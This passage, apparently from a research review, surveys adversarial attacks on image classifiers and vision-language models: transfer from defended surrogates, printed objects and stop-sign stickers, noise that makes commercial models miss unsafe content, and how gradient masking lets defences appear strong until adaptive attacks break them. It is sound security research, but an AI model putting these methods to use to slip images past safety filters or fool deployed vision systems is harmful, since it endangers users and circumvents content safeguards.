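| Dataset and victims | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 71.4 | 20.9 |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 2.5 | 9.0 |
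| ImageNet, undefended | 33.2 | 8.2 |
| ImageNet, defended | 1.7 | 4.2 |

Matching the surrogate to the victim worked better in every case. Ilyas and colleagues' theory of features offers an explanation. Noise made on an undefended network mostly changes non-robust features, which a defended network largely doesn't use, while noise made on a defended surrogate has to change features that both defended networks use.

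The difference is larger for an attacker who picks the best attack. OPS was the most harmful attack on defended CIFAR-10 models when the surrogates were undefended, adding 4.61 points of error. With a defended surrogate, the most harmful was VNI-FGSM, a relative of VMI-FGSM, which added 17.19 points, or 3.73 times as much. Tests that use only undefended surrogates can therefore seriously understate the damage. On ImageNet, Fenaux and colleagues put the ratio at 2.15.

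Defended models still resist transfer far better than undefended ones. Even after the increase of 17.19 points, their average error was only 29.5%, compared with 98.4% for undefended CIFAR-10 models under the best attack against them.

The surrogate needs to be defended but not especially robust. Fenaux and colleagues took ten defended CIFAR-10 models, from the weakest to the strongest, and used each to create adversarial examples against the other defended models. For every attack, the correlation between the surrogate's robustness and the attack's success was between −0.5 and 0.5. There was no consistent trend, though ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate link.

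An attack called LGV was an exception to the general pattern. It keeps training the surrogate at a high learning rate, which probably erases the effect of the defence. Even when it started from the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, it still raised the error rate of undefended victims by 89.5 percentage points.

The study also ranked two attacks in the opposite order from the 2026 benchmark, so the benchmark's ranking may not hold in general. On undefended ImageNet victims, OPS added 43.7 points of error and Admix, an older transformation attack, added 46.9. In the benchmark, OPS averaged 91.2% and Admix 56.6%. The benchmark's budget was four times as large, and Fenaux and colleagues didn't use the same surrogate for every attack, so either difference could explain the reversal.

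### Should a developer hide whether a model is defended?

If attackers do better by matching the victim, a developer who announces a defence helps them choose a surrogate. Fenaux and colleagues model this as a game in which the attacker and the developer each choose between a defended and an undefended model. For VNI-FGSM on ImageNet, the victim's error rates are:

| Attacker's surrogate | Undefended victim | Defended victim |
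|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

A developer who announces the choice should defend the model. The attacker then uses a defended surrogate, and the error rate is 36.41%. A developer who keeps the choice secret can do slightly better by sometimes leaving the model undefended, at a rate q that makes both surrogates equally good for the attacker:

58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

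This gives q = 21.5% and an expected error rate of 36.07%, so announcing the choice raises the developer's expected error rate by 0.34 percentage points. Across nine attacks and two datasets, announcing it raised the rate in 11 of 18 cases, by 0.02 to 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, announcing it made no difference on CIFAR-10 and raised the rate by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

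These effects are tiny compared with that of the defence, which in this example lowers the error rate from 58.16% to 36.41% even when the attacker knows about it. Secrecy also helps only if the developer sometimes deploys an undefended model. If the model is always defended, an attacker who assumes so is at no disadvantage.

The undefended models do better in the bottom row only because their error rate on ordinary images is 4.1 points lower, even though the noise adds more error to them. Noise from a defended surrogate adds 10.6 points of error to undefended victims and 8.1 to defended ones. The game therefore partly measures how much accuracy models lose on ordinary images when they are defended.

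Fenaux and colleagues argue that secrecy can add protection, though they acknowledge that it is often considered insufficient by itself. The standard objection in security to relying on secrecy is that secrets leak, so a system should stay safe even if the attacker knows how it works.

In their game, however, the attacker submits only one image. An attacker who can submit two can send one example from each kind of surrogate without knowing whether the model is defended. Against the 21.5% mixture, at least one of the two would succeed on about 41% of images or more. Against a developer who always defends, that figure would be at most about 38%, if images that the model gets wrong without an attack stay wrong. A second attempt would therefore make the secret mixture worse than an openly defended model.

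## Do the attacks work on printed objects and deployed services?

The attacks can work on printed objects and deployed services, but success on an image file does not reliably predict success there. A 3D-printed turtle fooled a classifier in 98 of 100 photographs, yet altered road signs fooled commercial cars in only two of 30 tested combinations. The best recent attacks on commercial vision-language models, which answer questions about images, succeed in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of tests, by a fairly lenient measure. There appears to be no publicly documented case of adversarial noise causing harm.

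### What must the noise survive?

In a benchmark, the classifier receives the exact pixel values that the attacker computed. When the image is printed, the printer only approximates the colours, and the camera's distance, angle and lighting alter the image further. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, add that an attacker can alter a road sign but not the scenery behind it, and that the change must be large enough for a camera to register. An uploaded file avoids the printer and camera, but the service may still resize or compress it.

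Kurakin and colleagues tested how much adversarial noise survives printing and photographing when the attacker hasn't designed it to. They printed adversarial images on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, cropped out each picture and gave it to Inception v3. The table gives the destruction rate, which is the share of working adversarial examples that the classifier labelled correctly again in the photographs. Each setting began with 102 random images.

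| Attack | 16 levels | 8 levels | 4 levels | 2 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 12.5% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 61.1% |
| I-FGSM | 40.4% | 52.1% | 52.4% | 71.7% |
| I-FGSM, least likely class as target | 72.2% | 86.3% | 90.3% | 82.1% |

FGSM survived printing and photography best, although it was the weakest attack on the original files. At 16 levels, the classifier was still 36% accurate on those files under FGSM, compared with 1% under the least-likely-class attack. Iterated attacks produce finer patterns, which are more easily destroyed. When Kurakin and colleagues used only images that had fooled the classifier with high confidence, I-FGSM's destruction rate at 16 levels rose from 40.4% to 60.0%. They suggest that iterated attacks reach high confidence through subtle adjustments that don't survive being photographed.

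Simulated changes gave similar results. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the FGSM and I-FGSM examples, while blur, random noise and JPEG compression destroyed up to 80% or 90% of the examples from iterated attacks. The photographs were also fairly easy cases because the phone pointed almost straight at the page in ordinary indoor light. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, notes that the printed examples seem to work only in such limited settings.

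### Averaging over the changes

An attacker who expects these changes can include them in the calculation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call their method expectation over transformation. It looks for an image x′ that solves

maximise E[log P(y\* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))]

where y\* is the target label and t is a random change, such as a rotation, a shift in brightness or added camera noise. E is the average over all such changes, d measures how different the two images look after the change, and λ sets the penalty for that difference. At each step, the attacker averages the gradient over a batch of random changes, much as some transfer attacks do to fool other models.

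The four-pixel example shows why this helps. Suppose a camera blurs the image by averaging the first two pixels and the last two. The noise (−, +, −, +), which turned cat into dog at a budget of 0.04, then cancels out. The noise (+, +, −, −) is unaffected, so it still produces fox, but only at a budget above 0.1. An attack that averages over blurred and sharp copies would favour the second pattern and need a larger budget. Athalye and colleagues likewise found that an attack generally needs a larger perturbation to survive a wider range of changes.

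The method also works on solid objects. The attacker changes the colours of the object's surface, and t now renders the object from a random viewpoint. Each pixel in the rendered image is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient is easy to compute.

Athalye and colleagues tested 200 pairs of objects and target labels in simulation, and the classifier gave the target label from 83.4% of viewpoints on average. They then 3D-printed two of the objects, a turtle and a baseball, and photographed each 100 times. Inception v3 labelled the turtle "rifle" in 82 photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16 and labelled it correctly in two. It labelled the baseball "espresso" in 59, gave it another wrong label in 31 and labelled it correctly in ten. The attack used the classifier's weights, and two objects are a small sample.

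Small changes can also survive printing. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the printing experiment with six images, but computed the loss from the classifier's predictions on the physical versions. With budgets of 2 to 16 levels, the attacks often reduced accuracy to zero.

An attacker without access to gradients needs many more queries to make adversarial examples that still work after the image is transformed. Ilyas and colleagues combined expectation over transformation with their query-based attack, NES, to make ten images that still fool the classifier when rotated by up to 30 degrees. Each took 3.78 million queries on average, about 150 times as many as their ordinary targeted examples, even though the allowed perturbation was twice as large.

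### Patches and stickers

An attacker who doesn't need to hide the change can print a patch and place it in the scene. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, find one patch p for all scenes by solving

maximise E[log P(y\* | A(p, x, l, t))]

where A pastes the patch into a photograph x at location l after a change t, and the average covers random photographs, locations and changes. The colours inside the patch have no perturbation budget.

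Brown and colleagues' patch for "toaster" worked better than a picture of a real toaster. In a physical test, VGG-16 labelled a banana on a table "banana" with 97% confidence. When they put the printed patch beside the banana, the label changed to "toaster" with 99% confidence. They suggest that a classifier limited to one label per image learns to pick the most salient object, and that the patch is more salient than any real object. The patch transferred poorly to a phone app whose model they had not used, working only when it filled a large part of the picture.

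Eykholt and colleagues made black and white stickers that look like graffiti on a stop sign. They solve

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + E[L(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ), y\*)]

Here M is a mask that confines the change to the stickers, and NPS is a penalty for colours that a printer can't reproduce. The images xᵢ include real photographs of the sign and synthetic variations, and Tᵢ moves and rotates the stickers to match the sign in each image.

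With the best sticker design, their classifier read the stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" from all 15 distances and angles in a stationary test. They also filmed the sign with a phone while driving towards it from about 250 feet away at up to 20 mph, and the classifier read it as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the sampled frames.

These rates come from a favourable set-up. Eykholt and colleagues had trained the classifier themselves, knew its weights and cropped the sign out of each image by hand. When the cropping was partly random, the attacks produced the target label 70% of the time on average. A car must also first find the sign with an object detector. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) reports that these attacks failed when Lu and colleagues tried them on leading detectors of the time, although Eykholt and colleagues later reported an improved version that fooled one.

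### Road signs and commercial cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the best test on real cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024 and tried to prevent them from detecting stop signs and 25 mph signs. They recreated three published attacks, including the graffiti stickers, generated each using two surrogate detectors, and drove past every altered sign three times.

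Two of the 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, sign and car worked, and both worked all three times. The success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests. Both successful attacks hid stop signs from the same car, but neither hid the speed limit sign from it.

One likely reason is that three of the four cars store a sign after detecting it once. They still registered it 60 seconds after the researchers removed it, and discarded it only after driving past its position. A patch that hides a sign must therefore work at every moment when the car could recognise the sign. If the car has ten independent chances to do so and the patch works 90% of the time on each, the patch hides the sign throughout only about 35% of the time. Storing signs helps an attacker who uses a fake one, because the car needs to detect it only once.

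But memory can't be the whole explanation, because the two successful attacks were on a car that remembers signs, while the one car that doesn't resisted all six versions. The tests may also have made hiding a sign harder than it would be on a road. At 5 mph, the cars took about 22 seconds to cover the last 50 metres and had many chances to read the sign.

*The Outline of Deception* (2025) uses research models to test printed patches that follow the edges of traffic signs. *PhysPatch* (2025) designs patches to attack driving systems built on vision-language models.

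### From image-labelling services to vision-language models

The early attacks over the internet were on image-labelling services. In 2017, Ilyas and colleagues made the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision. The service returned at most ten labels per image, the meaning of its scores was unclear, and there was no public list of possible labels. Like a targeted Boundary Attack, their method starts from a picture of the target class and moves it closer to the original, but the target label only has to stay among the labels returned.

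Vision-language models answer in sentences, so there may be no fixed label to change. Most recent attacks choose a target picture x\* instead and try to make the victim describe that. They are transfer attacks, with public image encoders as surrogates. A typical attack solves

maximise the average over surrogates m of cos(Eₘ(x + δ), Eₘ(x\*)) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where Eₘ(x) is the list of features that encoder m computes for an image and cos is cosine similarity.

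Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, used three CLIP models as surrogates and a budget of 16/255. Their attack matches features from several late layers of each encoder, not just the last, and uses captions as well as the target picture. Across 1,000 pairs of pictures, it averaged 77.1% success on ten commercial models, with 77.2% on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6. Halving the budget to 8/255 reduced average success on six of the ten models from 81.4% to 47.7%. Each image took about four minutes to make on one consumer graphics card.

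In *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) used five surrogates and the same budget. Their attack averaged 75.0% on six commercial models. In August 2026, it averaged 66.7% on five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. The best older attack averaged 45.2% on those five.

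An attack can become less effective as models change. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) introduced M-Attack and reported success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In Nie and colleagues' tests, M-Attack succeeded on 29.1% of images against GPT-5.4, though differences between the tests may explain part of the drop.

The noise can also work after an ordinary upload. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples that misled GPT, Gemini and Claude models through their normal browser interfaces. All three described an altered picture of a panda as a dog. These examples were selected, so they don't show how often the attack succeeds.

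### What counts as fooling a vision-language model?

In both sets of tests, the victim describes the altered picture and the target picture, and another language model scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. A score of about 0.5 or more counts as success, so an attack can succeed even if the victim's description gets details wrong or mentions that something is odd. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, a model described the altered image as "distorted" and "glitched" but still reported the boats from the target picture.

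Success rates are much lower at a stricter threshold. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (2026) also reports results at a threshold of 0.8, where its own attack succeeded on 17.7% of images against GPT-5.4 and M-Attack succeeded on 2.1%.

Questions with definite answers avoid this problem. *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) asks the model whether the image is a photo of its true label. Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models ordinary questions about pictures, and their attack cut average accuracy from 60.7% to 16.1%.

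They also asked two models whether images contained a specified kind of unsafe content, such as violence. On unsafe images, the attack cut GPT-5.5's detection rate from 76.3% to 9.1% and Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.7% to 1.0%. This task is close to ordinary image classification, and the results are stronger evidence of a practical risk than the similarity scores. More reasoning didn't reliably help. In the description test, the attack's success rate against GPT-5.5 rose from 64% with no reasoning to 70% with high reasoning effort.

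### Do real attackers use this noise?

There is little sign that real attackers use these methods. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, working with industry, could not identify a real attacker who computes gradients. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examined supposed real-world cases, mostly from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. It notes that some of the attacks on production systems were carried out by academics without malice. But the lack of known cases is weak evidence that none have happened, because an image that gets past a filter looks like any other upload.

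The usual explanation is that attackers have easier methods. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or take it down. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) argues that security teams give these attacks low priority because real adversaries use simple approaches.

One reply is that an attacker doesn't need to compute gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) raises the same objection about malware and answers that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best ones, as Square Attack does with images. Brown and colleagues point out that one person can compute a patch and share it online, so others only have to print it.

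The importance of the objection depends on whether a cruder trick would achieve the same goal. Covering a stop sign hides it from cars at least as well as a patch does, and needs no surrogate model. But someone trying to get a prohibited picture past a filter usually wants people to see it clearly afterwards. Blurring or covering the picture would prevent that, while noise within a small budget leaves it almost unchanged.

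## Why do many defences look strong and then fail?

Many defences block the attack used to test them without removing the adversarial examples. Most tests use the classifier's gradient to search for these examples, and a defence can make the gradient useless for that search while misclassified images remain as close to each original image as before. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can make a classifier with almost no robust accuracy appear to have 50% or more. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes over a decade in which stronger attacks kept breaking new defences, including ten detection methods that Carlini and Wagner evaded.

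### How does a gradient become useless?

The simplest way to make a classifier look strong is to scale up its logits. In the four-pixel example, cat, dog and fox score 0.30, 0 and −0.10. Multiplying every score by 1,000 changes no label, so the classifier is as easy to fool as before. But the probability of cat is now so close to 1 that a computer rounds it to 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss becomes zero, so FGSM and PGD leave the image unchanged, even though the step of 0.04 that turned cat into dog still works.

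*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports this problem in a CIFAR-10 classifier. An attack using the cross-entropy loss lowered the classifier's accuracy only from 81.3% on clean images to 79.7%. An attack using a loss that ignores the scale of the logits lowered it to 41.2%.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* identifies three causes of masking and a way round each:

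- Some defences include a step with no useful slope. Rounding pixels to a few levels, for example, has a slope of zero almost everywhere. The attacker runs the real step to get the classifier's output, but uses a smooth substitute when computing the gradient. For a step that barely changes the image, such as JPEG compression, the substitute can be to leave the image alone.
- Some defences change the image or the network at random, so a gradient from one run may be wrong for the next. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs, using the same expectation over transformation that makes noise survive printing.
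- Some defences run a network many times in a loop. Back-propagation then multiplies many slopes together, and the result can shrink to nothing or grow out of control. The attacker uses a substitute for the loop, or searches over variables that the loop leaves unchanged.

An attacker can also do without the victim's gradient, by transferring noise from another model or by querying the victim.

The 2018 paper examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. One of the seven, thermometer encoding, turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. The attackers replaced each jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp when computing the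 gradient, and accuracy fell to 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept about 50%. The encoding had therefore made the classifier less robust, because it weakened the attack used in training.

Masking can also arise without any such component. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) reports severe masking in classifiers whose parts all have ordinary gradients.

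### What are the warning signs?

The 2018 paper lists five results that suggest an attack has failed to optimise properly:

- A one-step attack does better than an iterated one.
- An attack without access to the gradient does better than a white-box attack.
- An unlimited budget doesn't bring the success rate to 100%.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.
- A larger budget doesn't raise the success rate.

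*Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of classifiers for paper ballots, shows the third sign. Even with a budget of 255/255, a momentum attack on the cross-entropy loss left one ResNet-20 with 16% accuracy instead of zero. The researchers concluded that the loss was masking the gradient and looked for a better attack.

The absence of these signs doesn't prove that a defence is sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had begun to treat the list as a sufficient test. They point out that some defences, particularly those that add random noise inside the network, mask gradients without showing all five signs.

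### What does AutoAttack catch?

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack so that researchers could test a defence without choosing any settings. It runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all four fail:

1. APGD-CE is a form of PGD that raises the cross-entropy loss. It starts with steps of twice the budget. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, and goes back to the best image so far.
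2. APGD-T uses the same steps with a different loss and aims at each of the nine most likely wrong labels in turn.
3. FAB looks for the nearest decision boundary, as DeepFool does.
4. Square Attack makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradient.

The loss in the second attack is a targeted form of the difference of logits ratio (DLR). The untargeted form is

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎)

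where z_y is the true label's logit and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. In the four-pixel example it equals −0.30/0.40, or −0.75. Multiplying the logits by 1,000 gives −300/400, which is still −0.75, so this form of masking has no effect on it.

The table gives robust accuracy for four CIFAR-10 defences, each named after its developers, at an ℓ∞ budget of about 8/255. The last column gives the developers' own figures.

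| Defence | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB | Square | All four | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
| Pang and colleagues | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |
| Wang and Zhang | 59.1% | 33.6% | 31.2% | 64.2% | 29.4% | 58.6% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |

The first defence is ordinary adversarial training, and the three gradient attacks give results within half a point of each other. Against the second, the cross-entropy loss is almost useless, while the DLR loss fools the classifier on every image. FAB is the best single attack against the third. Against the fourth, FAB fails completely. Square Attack beats every attack that uses gradients there, which is the second warning sign.

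AutoAttack produced lower robust accuracy than the developers had reported for 48 of the 49 models without random components. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8.

### Why does each defence need its own attack?

Croce and Hein offer AutoAttack as a minimum test. Its four attacks are fixed, so a defence can block all of them, by design or by accident. In an adaptive attack, the attacker instead studies the specific defence, works out which part stops the gradient, and builds a way round it.

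Testing a defence with adaptive attacks once is often not enough. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020), researchers broke 13 published defences whose developers had already tried adaptive attacks. No single strategy worked on all 13, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated.

*Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) partly contradicts that. Its tool, A³, searches combinations of techniques from earlier adaptive attacks. On 10 of 24 defences it found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the other 14 it did about as well or better. This shows that a search can recombine known techniques, but not that it can invent one for a new kind of defence.

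### The multi-resolution ensemble

The classifier in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) receives several copies of the image at different resolutions, each with random noise and small random shifts. It makes a separate prediction from each of many layers, because adversarial noise that fools the final layer often leaves the original object recognizable from earlier layers. A rule called CrossMax then adjusts the scores so that no single layer or class dominates, and takes one of the higher scores for each class, such as the third-highest, instead of the average.

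Without adversarial training, the classifier had about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Changes that fooled it also tended to look like the target class, as they do for many robust classifiers, which seemed to support the result.

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found two signs of masking. First, the loss surface around an image was full of spikes, mostly because of the random changes. Second, when they ran the original test attack on a classifier modified so that every image had an adversarial example nearby, the attack found one only 60% of the time.

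They then trained the defence with the published code and strengthened the attack in stages, starting from PGD. Each stage in the table includes the ones above it.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Noise computed with an average in place of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random changes | 27.5% | 19.5% |
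| More averaging, tuned steps and a margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Removing CrossMax from the gradient calculation gave the attack one of its largest gains. CrossMax uses only some of the layers' scores, and its selection changes as the image changes, so an attacker who follows its gradient keeps targeting a different layer. Averaging the scores instead gives a steady gradient, and noise computed with that gradient also fools the full defence. All of these attack techniques existed before the defence. The test used only 100 images, but the drop in accuracy was far larger than the standard deviations of roughly two to four points.

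The first version of this re-evaluation wrongly reported near-zero accuracy. Fort (2025) found in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that each round of the attack measured its budget from the previous round's output, so after 20 rounds the noise could reach 160/255 instead of the intended limit of 8/255. Zhang and colleagues corrected the error and now save the finished images for a separate program to check.

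Fort also tested a stronger version of the defence and measured a preliminary accuracy of more than 20% on CIFAR-100. He argues that some successful attacks shouldn't count, because people see the new class too. When he showed a lecture audience an altered house and an altered sea, most agreed with the classifier that they were a road and a mountain. But he showed only two images and gave the audience a short list of classes to choose from. Even if some attacks shouldn't count, that isn't enough to support the original claim of 48%.

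### Purification

A purifier is meant to remove adversarial noise before the classifier sees the image. In diffusion purification, the defence adds enough random noise to mask the attacker's noise, then uses a diffusion model to remove both. This creates two of the problems above. The gradient has to pass through every denoising step, and each run gives a slightly different image.

Approximating the gradient can inflate robust accuracy by weakening the attack, and testing each image only once can inflate it by hiding part of the risk. For example, if an adversarial image fools a randomised classifier on 30% of runs, a single trial will usually record the attack as a failure. An attacker who can submit the same image ten times has a 97% chance of at least one success. Having the classifier vote over many runs would stop this particular attacker.

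According to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), Kassis and colleagues found in 2025 that the robustness of diffusion purification collapses once the attacker computes the gradient correctly and samples enough of the randomness. Voting over several runs did not prevent this, and a second group confirmed the findings.

PixelDefend, an earlier purifier built on a different kind of image generator, failed in a similar way. Its developers reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031. They had dismissed the idea of attacking through the whole system, citing vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. The 2018 paper used a substitute for the purifier's gradient and reduced accuracy to 9%.

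### A classifier trained by reinforcement learning

Zou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, used reinforcement learning to train the classifier instead of the attacker. For each training image, the classifier picks a label a and receives a reward r of 1 if the label is right and 0 if it is wrong. Half of the time, the training procedure picks the label at random to encourage exploration. The loss is

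−r · log p(a)

where p(a) is the classifier's probability for that label. A wrong pick therefore changes nothing, and a right pick gives the same update as ordinary cross-entropy training. By this formula, the method amounts to ordinary training that skips many images at random. With ten classes, an image that the classifier already labels with near certainty counts about 55% of the time, and one that it gets badly wrong counts only about 5% of the time.

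The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a network with six layers. The last two columns add adversarial training.

| Test | Ordinary | Reinforcement learning | Ordinary, adversarial | Reinforcement learning, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90.7% | 88.5% | 90.1% | 87.6% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget of 7.0 | 5.0% | 55.8% | 5.0% | 48.6% |
| PGD, ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 | 13.4% | 15.8% | 25.1% | 38.5% |
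| APGD-CE | 15.4% | 16.7% | 24.9% | 36.3% |
| Square Attack | 11.6% | 12.0% | 19.6% | 32.4% |
| Noise from the ordinary network | 5.8% | 8.3% | 9.5% | 30.9% |

The headline result, 55.8% in the second row, comes from a failed attack. The attack's ℓ2 budget of 7.0 is 14 times the 0.5 that Ilyas and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, and is enough to change every pixel value by about 32 brightness levels. Almost no classifier should withstand changes that large, yet an undefended ResNet-18 kept 46% accuracy under the same attack.

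Zou and colleagues' other results show how far off the figure is. An ℓ∞ perturbation of at most 16/255 has an ℓ2 length of at most 3.5, well within the budget of 7.0. PGD with that ℓ∞ budget cut the reinforcement-learning classifier's accuracy to 4.2%. If both tests used the same trained network, its robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 7.0 can't be much above 4.2%. By the same reasoning, the version with adversarial training has a robust accuracy of at most about 8.5%, not 48.6%.

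Zou and colleagues attribute the failure of PGD to smaller and less stable gradients. During the attack, successive gradients had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 on the ordinary classifier and about −0.2 on the other, so PGD kept partly undoing its own steps. They prove that small gradients and inconsistent steps limit how far PGD can get, but the proof doesn't cover attacks that take another path. The small gradients are also a doubtful explanation, because ℓ2 PGD divides each gradient by its length. PGD may instead have overshot, which could be tested with shorter steps. Each step had a length of 0.3, which is the entire budget in Domico and colleagues' tests.

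They suggest that APGD closed the gap because it is a stronger, adaptive attack, but the change of norm may matter more. They give AutoAttack's budget as 7.0 without naming the norm, but the APGD scores are close to those of plain PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, where the gap was already only two points. The Square Attack row probably shows the accuracy left after all four parts of AutoAttack, since the figures never rise from one part to the next.

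Noise made on the ordinary network and transferred to the reinforcement-learning classifier cut its accuracy to 8.3%, while noise made on the classifier itself left it at 55.8%. A white-box attack should never do so much worse than a transferred one. Zou and colleagues agree that their training hides adversarial examples without removing them.

### What does the remaining lead show?

Reinforcement learning combined with adversarial training kept a lead over the ordinary classifier of 11 to 13 percentage points in the ℓ∞ tests and 21 points against transferred noise. Gradient masking is unlikely to explain the whole lead, because transferred noise and Square Attack don't use the classifier's gradient. The combined method probably produced a more robust CIFAR-10 classifier than the ordinary one.

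But it isn't clear that reinforcement learning was the cause. The reinforcement-learning classifiers trained for 2,000 epochs, or passes through the training images, while the ordinary ones trained for 100. Even with some images skipped, the combined method could learn from far more adversarial examples. A fair test would give ordinary adversarial training the same number of useful updates, or at least the same computing time.

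The lead also shrinks on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, the combined method scored 18.0% under APGD-CE, while ordinary adversarial training scored 19.0%. The combined method was about one point ahead on both CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 in the last column of the AutoAttack results, but its accuracy on clean ImageNet-100 images was 12 points lower.

The CIFAR-10 comparison also uses a weak baseline, which Zou and colleagues trained against one-step noise with a budget of only 3/255. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 classifier keeps 44.0% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 32.4% for the combined method, although differences between the networks may explain some of the gap.

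Finally, nobody has designed an attack specifically for this defence, as Zou and colleagues acknowledge. An attacker could start from noise that transfers well and refine it with shorter steps, or try several losses and restarts. Both adversarially trained classifiers also use TRADES, a training method that balances accuracy on clean and altered images, and Talluri cites evidence that TRADES can mask gradients under some settings. Thermometer encoding also seemed to improve on adversarial training alone, until a better attack showed that it had made the results worse. The lead of 11 to 13 points is therefore best treated as provisional.

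### Can software or language models do the testing?

Talluri's AUTO-ART screens a classifier for gradient masking before running attacks that need more computation. In tests on CIFAR-10 models, 92% of the configurations it flagged had masked gradients. The other 8% were false alarms, but the figure doesn't show how many masked defences the screening missed, which matters more to someone who trusts a classifier because it wasn't flagged.

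A language model could in principle read a defence's code and design an attack for it. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 75 defences. Of these, 24 came from a self-study course and had code written to be easy to understand, and 51 were research implementations. The model had to alter 1,000 images within a fixed ℓ∞ budget. A defence counted as broken if its accuracy on these images fell below half its clean accuracy.

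Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises. It also broke some of the 51 research defences, though the paper reports nine in one place and six in another. The newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke only 13 exercises but 11 research defences, so success on the exercises was a poor guide to success on real code.

The agent worked in four stages. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got 31 of the 51 research defences to run in the required form and made 22 of them differentiable. FGSM then worked on 13 and PGD on 11. Much of the difficulty was therefore ordinary programming. No model broke any of the 16 defences written in an early version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that version didn't contain.

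Masking caused many of the remaining failures. In one case, the model replaced a blocked gradient with the gradient of the sum of the pixels. The code ran without error, but that gradient contains no information about the classifier. When a gradient existed but pointed in the wrong direction, the models never found the right fix.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. The main obstacle in the first two stages was working with large, messy codebases. Language models have since become much better at this, so current models could probably achieve much higher success rates.

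## Which defences hold up, and at what cost?

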